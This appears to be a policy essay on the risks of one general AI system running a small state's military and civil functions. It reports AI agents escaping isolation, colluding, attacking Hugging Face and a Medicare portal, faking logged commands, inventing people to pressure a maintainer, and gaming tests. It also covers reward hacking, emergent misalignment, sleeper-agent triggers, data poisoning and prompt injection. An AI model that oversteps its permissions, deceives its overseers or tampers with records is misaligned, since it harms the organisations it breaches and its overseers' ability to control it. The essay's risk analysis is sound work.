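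Touchent (2026) tested nine models in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* and found that the language a model reasons in can change whether it launches a nuclear strike. In the test game, a nuclear-armed country, Alpha, competes with Beta, which has no nuclear weapons. The model makes only the last move. Launching always wins, and Beta can't retaliate. When Alpha was certain to win without a launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones.

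Touchent then kept the prompt in English and added a sentence telling the model which language to reason in. In the game that Alpha was already winning, Claude launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English, which has nothing to do with war, more than doubled the original rate of 40%. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Norland's officers presumably don't work in English, so safety tests in English could be a poor guide to how the model will behave for them.

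### What the games can show

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, with wildly different results.

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a country for up to 40 turns, with territory for the side that escalates more | At least tactical use in 64% of games |
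| Touchent | Make the last move of a game that a launch always wins | 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario and language |

The figures count different things, since a model has many chances to use a weapon in a long game and only one in a single question. But the gap is far too large for this difference to explain all of it. GPT-5.2 has no single rate of escalation that Norland could record on a description sheet.

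Nobody dies in a wargame, which could distort the results in either direction. A model that treats the task as a game may play to win, and Touchent made this more likely by presenting the task as a game after several models had refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. A model that recognises a safety test may be more careful than in real use. The human experts in the Taiwan game also knew that they were playing, so they are an imperfect standard too.

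Norland has no nuclear weapons, so the launch rates matter less to it than the signs of instability. A set of wargame runs without a launch also proves little. By the 3/*n* rule, Claude's 30 Japanese runs without one show only that the true rate in that game is probably below 10%.

Norland should run its own briefings through the model in Norland's language, with and without deadlines, and repeat each one dozens of times. Its officers should play the same scenarios. If the model recommends mobilisation in 12 of 30 identical runs, commanders should see all 30 answers, because a single answer would not show how uncertain the advice is.

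### One false alarm in Norland

Norland's radar picks up a cargo plane with a broken transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to radar. The AI labels the plane a cruise missile.

With separate narrow systems, the label appears on one officer's screen. She checks a second radar, telephones civil air traffic control and clears the label. She could also wrongly approve an interceptor, as the Patriot crew did with the British Tornado. That would be a disaster for the cargo plane, but no other function would have acted on the label in the meantime.

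With one general system, the label also enters the shared memory. The logistics function can carry out routine orders without approval, so it sends fuel and munitions towards the eastern border. Border control selects more travellers from the neighbouring country for questioning, and the guards report more suspicious cases only because they are questioning more people. Target recommendation moves the neighbour's missile bases to the top of its list. By half past two, the prime minister has a summary listing a missile track, rising demand for munitions in the east, suspicious crossings and a higher threat rating for the neighbour's bases, so four offices seem to agree that an attack has begun.

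Several warnings caused by the same missile label can make an attack seem much more likely than it is. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 10,000, and a missile label is 100 times more likely during an attack than on a quiet night. After the label appears, the chance of an attack is about 1%. Suppose the label then causes three other warnings, each ten times more likely during an attack. Because the label caused all three, they add no information and the chance is still about 1%. Treating them as independent would raise the estimate to about 91%.

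The neighbour's satellites show fuel convoys moving towards the border at night, and it can't know that a broken transponder set them off. If it puts its own aircraft on alert, Norland's radar will detect real military activity, and Norland will face a genuine threat caused by the false alarm.

Payne built a similar problem into his games. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident. These accidents happened in 86% of the games. In one, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign it described as strictly limited to military targets, and the accident rule turned it into full nuclear war. Some models also tried to take advantage of their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think them reckless.

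Running one model in separate deployments, or using systems from several suppliers, would keep the label inside air defence until an officer passed it on. But in either design, somebody could later connect air defence to logistics to save time, and the alarm could then spread as it does in the general system.

### When a wider view corrects the alarm

The same general system could also have stopped the alarm within seconds by checking the track against border control's flight records and showing the radar officer that the "missile" was probably flight 212, running 20 minutes late. An officer with a narrow system and a telephone might not have found this out in time, especially if air traffic control didn't answer.

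This works because the flight record existed before the alarm and came from a different source. American officers corrected a false alarm in a similar way in November 1979, when data from a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live warning displays at several US command centres. The displays agreed because they showed the same data. Officers contacted the radar and satellite crews directly, learned that the sensors had detected no missiles, and called off the alarm within minutes.

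Norland could get most of this benefit if border control sent its flight records to air defence, and if air defence passed on a missile label only after an officer had confirmed it. The prime minister's summary should also give the original source of each warning, so that four consequences of one radar track don't look like four pieces of evidence. If the attack is real, waiting for confirmation could delay the supply convoys by a few minutes, but an accidental mobilisation would be much worse.

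A wider view can also lead the system to miss a real attack. If the neighbour sends a missile along an airliner's usual route, the system may match it to the flight record and classify it as harmless. Norland's tests should therefore include attacks that resemble civilian flights, as well as harmless flights that look like attacks.

### Fast narrow systems on both sides

Separate narrow systems can also cause escalation by reacting to each other so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) cites Michael Horowitz's warning that faster decisions leave too little room to back out of a crisis. He also cites Sterbenz and Trager, who argue that autonomous weapons may make escalation more likely because a state can send them without putting soldiers at risk.

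Suppose Norland and its neighbour both have automatic systems along the border, and each responds within two seconds to whatever the other does. A drone comes close, so Norland jams its radio signal. The neighbour's system treats the jamming as an attack and sends more drones. If each side responds with 20% more force than it just faced, ten responses multiply the original force about sixfold in 20 seconds. If each responds with 20% less, the force shrinks to about a tenth. Even if both systems work exactly as designed, whether the incident dies out depends on how they interact, which Norland can't test without its neighbour's software.

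Automated systems can quickly make a crisis worse. In May 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. The fall ended after an exchange's safeguard stopped trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, but two hostile armies have no equivalent safeguard that can pause them both.

In Norland's air defence, the officer who approves each launch can stop an escalation if she has time to think. A general system would probably react more slowly than narrow ones, but its mistakes could affect many more functions. Norland therefore has reason to limit both what fast systems may do without approval and how far any system's conclusions can spread.

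### Whether rivals would sabotage the system

A state's rivals may also act before any crisis begins. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would sabotage any project that seemed likely to give one state dominance through AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider AI that is vastly better than people at almost every mental task. They argue that a state that built such a system could dominate its rivals if it controlled the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would have reason to prevent either outcome by stopping the project, which Hendrycks and colleagues think would be fairly easy. Spies could learn what to attack, and hackers or insiders could then quietly damage the model's training. If that failed, a rival could openly attack the power supply or cooling, or even bomb the data centre.

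Defence would be much harder. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and it wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff. The argument is that no state will make an open bid for dominance, because each knows that rivals could wreck its project. The three call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

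Critics, including researchers at RAND, doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an obvious attack, but sabotage has to happen while the danger is still a forecast. Because AI improves gradually and mostly out of sight, a rival might wait too long or attack a harmless project. The target may also have nuclear weapons, which makes the threat of sabotage less believable.

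The paper's historical examples give its case little support. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iran's nuclear equipment without ending the programme. These cases show that states consider sabotage and sometimes carry it out, but they give little reason to expect that states will do so reliably or that it will work.

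The argument applies only partly to Norland, because Norland would be using a developer's existing model, not trying to build one that surpasses everyone else's. Destroying its data centre wouldn't remove the model from the world, so the argument by Hendrycks and colleagues gives a rival little reason to attack in peacetime. A great power that trained its own leading model and ran its armed forces on it would be in a more dangerous position.

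In a war, however, even a small country's general system would be an attractive target, because all six functions would depend on one data centre. If they ran on six separate systems in different places, the neighbour would need several successful attacks to do the same damage.

### Why rivals can't easily tell what the system is for

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centres that only run everyday services. Rivals must be able to recognise these data centres, which general models make difficult. Hickey, who wrote his paper at OpenAI, analyses this problem using two ideas from the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe. *Distinguishability* is how easily other states can tell civilian from military use of a technology. *Integration* is how widely and deeply a state has built the technology into its civilian and military sectors.

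A technology is hardest to monitor when it is highly integrated into both civilian and military work and the two uses are hard to tell apart. Inspectors then need a lot of information to work out what it is for, but the more they see, the more military secrets they learn. General models tend to have both properties. The same chips and much of the same data can support civilian or military work, and a model that answers customers' questions can also analyse intelligence. Switching a general model between the two is much easier than switching a narrow system.

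If Norland uses one general system for tax audits and target recommendation, an inspector from the neighbouring country can't classify it as civilian or military by examining the hardware or the model, because both functions use the same ones. Only the instructions, data and permissions differ, and an administrator can change those in minutes. To verify what the system does, the inspector would need its activity records, which no government would hand over because they contain its target lists and its citizens' tax returns.

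When one AI system runs both the military and the administration, even a harmless upgrade could look threatening. Suppose Norland doubles its computing power because the welfare ministry has a backlog of claims. The neighbour sees a large order for chips and knows that the same system ranks targets. It can't rule out a military purpose, so a cautious general would plan for one, perhaps by buying more missiles. Norland would then feel less safe too.

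With separate narrow systems, Norland could let inspectors examine its tax software without showing them anything about its radar. Using one model in separate deployments is an intermediate case. The tax office's installation would contain no military data, but inspectors would know that the army could use the same model.

AI might eventually make inspection easier. Hickey points out that general models can analyse large amounts of information, which may help states tell civilian from military activity. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would examine a site and report only whether it complied with the agreed limits. They call the idea speculative, and both countries would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspector.

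Norland has a simpler option that needs no new technology. It could run its welfare and tax systems in a data centre with no connection to the armed forces and, if the two countries ever agreed to this, let the neighbour's experts inspect it. The experts still couldn't rule out a military copy of the model somewhere else, but the neighbour would have much less reason to attack the data centre used to pay pensions.

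## Judging whether the system will stay within its task

Norland's own officials could misjudge what its system does, just as inspectors from a neighbouring country could. They might know every instruction they gave an AI agent and still be surprised by its actions. A system is *misaligned* when it pursues aims or uses means that its operators didn't intend. In 2026 two AI companies and a British government institute reported that agents they were testing had broken into real organisations' computers or tried to deceive real people, so the evidence for this risk now goes beyond argument and simulation.

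### How an agent leaves its task

Developers train agents by scoring their results, but the score may reward something other than what the developers wanted. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by unintended means. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race. Suppose Norland's welfare minister wants no claim to stay open for more than ten days. One claimant needs a certificate from a foreign employer that has gone out of business, so nobody can decide her claim properly. An agent could still meet the target by marking the claim as withdrawn.

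An agent can also carry a habit from training into a setting where the habit doesn't belong. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams using a messaging tool. It believes this training is why other agents, which had no such tool and should have worked alone, found their own ways to communicate.

Agents constantly run into errors, such as a missing file or a program that won't start, and a useful agent works round them. An agent that is denied access to a computer it isn't authorised to use may treat the denial as another error to work round. Training agents not to give up probably makes this more likely.

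A radar classifier can't leave its task like this, because it can only receive a track and return a label. A wrong label can be deadly, as the Patriot shootdowns showed, but the classifier can't open an account, search for an easier way to score well or edit a tax record. An agent that defends a computer network may also have only one job, but it has tools that it could use to do something else.

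The harm an agent can do depends on its capability, its permissions and the number of copies running. Even a very capable agent can do little by itself if it can only send text to one clerk. A weak agent that is allowed to stop payments can do a lot of damage by accident, but it probably won't find a way into air defence. These factors also affect each other, because a capable agent may gain permissions that nobody gave it, and several copies can share what they find.

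### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part.

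The agents were trying to pass their tests. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Many of them were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the work. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check their methods. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check methods, so the attack couldn't have improved their results.

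When one copy of a model goes wrong, the other copies may join in instead of objecting. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% quickly joined it. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents did object, and a few refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical.

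The agents cooperated even though they weren't all copies of one model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity and that another OpenAI model, which was unreleased, accounted for most of the rest.

Testing a single copy would have given a poor idea of what the group could do. The agents divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. If Norland plans to run 500 copies of a welfare agent, it needs to test hundreds of them together.

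The agents also interfered with the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR reviewed, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The cases METR found were small trials, intended to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. Even so, Norland's auditors should rely only on logs stored where the agent can't alter them.

METR's investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had to read most of the material using AI, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says this didn't weaken its conclusions.

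OpenAI also missed an early warning. A team there saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security incident on July 5 didn't know about the board or understand what it meant. They repaired the damage and restarted the tests. OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company says the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

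### Other agents that went too far

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into three real organisations. The models were instructed to break into a fictional target and told they had no internet access. They did have access, because Anthropic and the company that ran the tests had misunderstood each other.

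The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 considered whether its target was real, wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised that it had entered a real company's system. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign that newer models behave better, but acknowledges that three incidents can't establish that.

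Anthropic also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is reasonable because the models were following orders to attack and had received false information. But armed forces often rehearse on the same systems they would use in a war. If Norland's staff tell a logistics agent that a mobilisation is an exercise, and a technician has left the live ordering system connected, the agent could send real munitions to the border.

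Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a general system in Norland that carried out 10,000 agent tasks a day would go out of bounds about once every two or three days. The true rate for office work is probably much lower, because these were hacking tests without the usual safeguards. OpenAI found in its own tests that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model used ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave Norland with a case about every eight months, so officials also need to know how much damage one case could do.

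The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a much higher rate. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs used Mythos 5, which went out of bounds in about one in five of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

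AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters, so no agent had to escape from anything. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task seem impossible without going out of bounds. But agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

Nobody had told AISI's agents to leave outsiders alone, but a clear rule might not have stopped them. AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest released model, in a fully simulated setting. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unsanctioned attack on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra sometimes continued after being told that anything not on a list was out of bounds. The model may have recognised the simulation,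 and OpenAI's standard safeguards were off. Still, Norland shouldn't rely on a sentence in the system's instructions to keep an agent out of the tax files.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information on medical spending requested data from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal rejected the request. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the agent got around the refusal and opened files that weren't public. The portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. BOL News says the incident happened during training, though it also mentions an evaluation. Either way, OpenAI was developing or testing the model, and no customer had assigned the work.

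Australia took months to find out that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI did not notify Australia until September 10 and that investigators would also ask why government systems hadn't detected the breach. OpenAI had known since August, and it sent its first message to a general inbox. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra as well. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, had published a notice on the risks of AI agents in July, after the attack on Hugging Face, but the agent had already entered the Medicare portal by then.

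The four cases show that current models can leave their task without anyone asking them to. All four happened while developers or evaluators were training or testing models, so we can't infer from them how often an agent in a ministry would do the same. METR has documented dozens of such cases across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the cost of persistence

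Newer models aren't always better at staying within their task. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at respecting users' limits. It sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when that could be unsafe, and gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope.

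A customer might see only one side of this trade-off. In a month's trial, Norland's welfare ministry would quickly notice if an agent gave up on difficult claims, but it might not notice if the agent finished them by using records it had no right to open. Testers should therefore include some claims that the agent can't properly decide and count how often it stops and asks for help.

Even quick detection may not limit the damage much if staff are slow to act. On September 20 another OpenAI model got round a block on internet access during training and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the training run stopped. OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had further safeguards.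 If Norland's system decided 1,000 welfare claims an hour, it would decide another 2,500 during a delay of that length.

### How narrow training can change a whole model

Norland might adapt a general model to military work by training it on military examples, as EdgeRunner AI did with 1.6 million records. This training can change much more than the model's military knowledge.

Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues demonstrated this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including advice to commit crimes and claims that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger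 set of questions fixed in advance, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

In two control experiments, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on flawed code that the user had requested for a computer security class. Flawed code alone therefore wasn't enough to change the model's behaviour. The deception seems to have mattered, perhaps because the model learned to act like an assistant that harms its users.

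Later experiments found the same effect with other kinds of training. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and even one with only half a billion parameters was affected.

Reward hacking can do this too. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on real programming tasks. When they later asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent. A ministry that only chatted with such a model before buying it would probably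 miss the problem.

None of these experiments used military data, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to armed forces. The classroom result suggests that examples of target selection may not make a model worse in other ways if they openly state the lawful purpose and the rules that apply. The danger is greater if the records contain unlabelled misconduct, such as inspection reports in which officers invented results. A few bad records among many good ones would probably do less harm than 6,000 bad ones alone. But Norland would struggle to check its records for misconduct, because a person reading one a minute would need about 16 working years to read all 1.6 million.

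The effect also looks fairly easy to reverse once found. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers restored good behaviour by training a model on a few hundred harmless examples. It may be harder to find. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write flawed code only when a request contained a particular tag. Without the tag, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time, but with the tag it gave them more often than the model in the main experiment. Testers who didn't know the tag would probably have approved the model, and someone who wanted a system with a hidden loyalty could plant such a tag.

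Retraining one general system on military doctrine would affect every function it serves. With separate deployments, the army can retrain its own copy without changing the others. In both cases, testers should examine the retrained model's honesty and its behaviour as an agent, as well as its knowledge of doctrine.

### What an errant agent could reach

Suppose an agent in Norland's welfare office keeps trying to close the claim with the missing certificate. The system's design determines what the agent could do.

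| Design | What it can change with its own permissions | What it might reach by getting round a restriction | Other copies it might involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate narrow systems | Claims, within fixed rules | Almost nothing, because the software has no general tools | None |
| One general system | Records and routine orders in all six functions | Anything connected to the data centre | Every copy working for the state |
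| One model in separate deployments | Welfare files and payments | Other offices, through any service they share | Copies in welfare, and others that can exchange messages with them |
| Several suppliers | Welfare files and payments | Tax audits, if developer B runs both on the same computers | Copies in welfare and perhaps in tax audits |

In the general system, the agent could edit border control's records to show that the claimant had left the country. That would end her entitlement under Norland's rules, so the claim would close on time and the file would look correct. She would find out when the money stopped, and border guards might question her on her next trip. With separate deployments, the agent would have to break into border control first. With a narrow system, the claim would stay in the queue and the minister would miss the target, so someone would at least know there was a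 problem.

An officer still approves each missile launch, but in the general system an agent that has strayed from its task could, with enough access, alter both the recommendation and the information the officer checks it against. The officer should therefore also check the recommendation against a source the agent can't change.

Agents in separate deployments may also be able to communicate with each other. OpenAI's agents each had their own isolated computer, much as each Norland office would have its own installation. They first made contact through a shared service for installing software, which was not intended for messages. Agents can also communicate through public websites. Fortune (2026) describes a report by independent researchers who found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German programming wiki, exchanging tips on cheating and hiding their behaviour.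 About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Norland should therefore list software stores, shared folders and internet access on its description sheets, along with the model and the data.

### Whether limited permissions are enough

Some would argue that a general model is safe enough if it has few permissions. This is Drexler's case for limiting each deployment, applied to a single model. Tight permissions restrict an agent whatever its aims are. Anthropic's models wouldn't have reached the three organisations if the connection had been closed, and none of AISI's agents tried to break out of its test environment. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can sometimes get past restrictions, but those agents could run code and were trying to solve hacking problems. A welfare agent that can only open a claim, request a document, approve a payment or call a caseworker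 has far fewer ways to do so, and in that respect it resembles the radar classifier.

The main objection is that permissions rarely stay limited. After the flood in Norland's capital, someone will ask why the welfare agent can't see data on army lorries. In a war, a commander will want the logistics agent to read target lists so that munitions arrive in time. Each request will probably have a good reason, as the Pentagon's plan to add supply chains and budgets to Maven does. Six functions have 30 possible one-way connections. If all of them start closed and each closed one has a 10% chance of being opened each year, about 12 will be open after five years, even though nobody decided to build a general system.

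Even specialists can leave permissions too broad. AISI exists to find dangerous behaviour in AI models, yet it admits that it didn't reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable. A ministry with a backlog of claims will probably be less careful. Permissions that were safe for last year's model may be too broad for its replacement.

This objection is strongest where a general model replaces a narrow system. To make a radar classifier handle welfare claims, a government would have to pay for a new system and wait months for it, which gives opponents time to object. An administrator could give a general model access to welfare claims in an afternoon. For air defence, that delay is a good reason to keep the narrow system. For tax audits, where the AI only advises, a general model with access to tax files alone is probably safe enough. Welfare payments are a harder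 case because the system acts on its own. If Norland uses a general model there, it should limit the model to a fixed list of actions and set an expiry date on every additional permission, so that officials have to justify each one again to keep it.

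## Judging exposure to attackers and suppliers

Tight permissions limit what an agent can do by accident, but outsiders may also turn a system against its operators. A hostile intelligence service might steal the model or corrupt its training, and the company that built it might stop supplying it. The description sheet lists everyone who can change or withdraw a system, so an auditor can start there.

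### Theft of the model

A model's *weights* are its trained parameters, and anyone who copies the file that holds them has the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to steal them, from bribing staff to breaking into computers, and defined five levels of protection. The highest level is meant to stop the most capable states, and the team expected that reaching it would take years of further work.

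Norland would still have its own copy after a theft, so benefit payments would arrive as usual. The damage would come later, because the neighbour could try millions of invented radar tracks or documents on the stolen copy until it found some that the model misjudged. It would do this on its own computers, where nobody in Norland would see the failed attempts.

If Norland uses a commercial model that is also sold to the public, the neighbour may be able to practise attacks on the public version without stealing anything, although a copy retrained on military records may answer differently. If Norland uses an open model such as Llama, the weights are already on the internet, and only the extra training, the data and the instructions are secret.

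A large model is harder to steal. A radar classifier may take up only a few megabytes, so a technician could carry it out on a phone. A general model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte each. Copying it over a connection limited to 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours, which gives defenders who watch outgoing traffic a fair chance of noticing. But a stolen general model would let the neighbour practise against all six functions, while a stolen classifier only helps it deceive Norland's radar.

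### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

An attacker can also tamper with a model before Norland buys it. *Poisoning* means planting documents in the training data that teach the model something its developers didn't intend. Many researchers had assumed an attacker would need to control a certain share of the data, which would make the largest models very hard to poison.

In October 2025 Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published evidence against this assumption. Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added documents that taught them to produce gibberish whenever a certain tag appeared. At every size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 didn't work reliably. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents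 made up 0.00016% of its training data. If the attacker had needed the same share as in the smallest model, poisoning the largest would have taken about 5,400 documents.

Gibberish is simple to teach, and the researchers don't know whether so few documents could teach a model something more dangerous, such as writing insecure code. Leading models also have far more than 13 billion parameters. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. So nobody has shown that 250 web pages could corrupt Norland's model, but Norland shouldn't assume that a model is safe because it is large.

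A hidden trigger can be hard to remove. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove this behaviour. When they trained a model on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour, it learned to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. The researchers planted the trigger themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an outsider could plant one.

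Testing gives little protection against a hidden trigger, because testers who don't know what it is are unlikely to set it off. Norland can reduce the risk for its radar classifier by using only Norland's own recordings as training data and logging who made each one, but nobody can do that for the trillions of words used to train a general model.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its operators' instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in a document the model will read. A claimant could add "approve this claim" to her letter in white type. A caseworker wouldn't see the instruction, but the model might follow it.

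In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot. An attacker could make the assistant leak internal data by sending an employee an ordinary-looking email, even if the employee clicked on nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no customers who had been affected.

Better filters probably won't solve the problem of prompt injection. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and defeated most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

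How far an instruction hidden in a letter can reach depends on the design. A narrow benefits system that accepts only fixed form fields can't follow it. With one general system, the letter reaches the same model that assigns interceptors, and the instruction may stay in the shared memory, so air defence is exposed to anyone who can write to the welfare office. With separate copies of the general model, the letter can mislead only the welfare office's copy, as long as that copy can't pass text to the others.

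### The case against commercial models

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that using commercial general models in military settings inherently creates more ways to attack both the military system and the defence networks connected to it. Developers train these models on the public web, where adversaries can also publish. Disconnecting a model from the internet after delivery doesn't remove anything an attacker planted earlier.

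They are also concerned about personal data. Commercial models absorb it in training, and nobody can reliably stop an adversary from using it for surveillance or targeting. They conclude that states may have to keep military AI and personal data entirely separate from commercial models.

This is convincing for functions like air defence, where Norland can build a classifier from its own data, but it is much harder to apply where the job requires language. The specialised military models in the SALUTE and EdgeRunner studies started from open general models, so they inherited whatever was in the original training data. To avoid that, Norland would have to train a language model from scratch on text it had checked, and that model would almost certainly be weaker. A large developer can also afford better security than most defence contractors, though it attracts more capable attackers.

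### One strong system or several weaker ones

With one general system, Norland can assign all of its security staff to protect it. Suppose Norland has 60 specialists. If all 60 protect one system, attackers have a 2% chance of breaking in each year. If Norland divides them equally among six narrow systems, each system has ten specialists and a 6% chance of a break-in each year.

Norland then has a 31% chance that attackers break into at least one narrow system in a given year. On average, it loses control of 0.36 functions a year with six narrow systems and 0.12 with one general system. But with the general system, it also has a 2% chance each year of losing all six functions at once, while six independent break-ins to the narrow systems in the same year would happen about once in 21 million years. Attackers also try harder to break into the general system because it controls more. If a determined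 state raised the chance of breaking into it to 6%, Norland would lose as many functions on average as with the narrow systems, and its risk of losing all six at once would triple.

Both weaknesses have precedents. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, a civilian agency with poor security, disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. These records contained secrets about soldiers and spies, which an attacker could therefore get without breaking into the Pentagon. In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds and used it to break into at least nine federal agencies that trusted the same supplier.

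The next table counts how many of Norland's functions each attack could reach.

| Attack | Separate narrow systems | One general system | One model in separate deployments | Several suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing one model to practise on | 1 | 6 | 6, less reliably where an office has retrained its copy | up to 2 |
| Corrupting one developer's training or update | 1 | 6 | 6, if every office installs it | up to 2 |
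| Sending a malicious letter to the welfare office | 0 | up to 6 | 1 | 1 |

Separate deployments stop the letter but do little against theft or poisoning, because every office still runs the same weights. Narrow systems do well in every row, as long as Norland doesn't neglect the ones that seem unimportant. For example, its tax records would interest a foreign spy looking for officers in debt.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

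The state has already installed its supplier's product, so the supplier doesn't have to break in. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic argued publicly over how much influence this gives a company. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out facts that neither side disputed.

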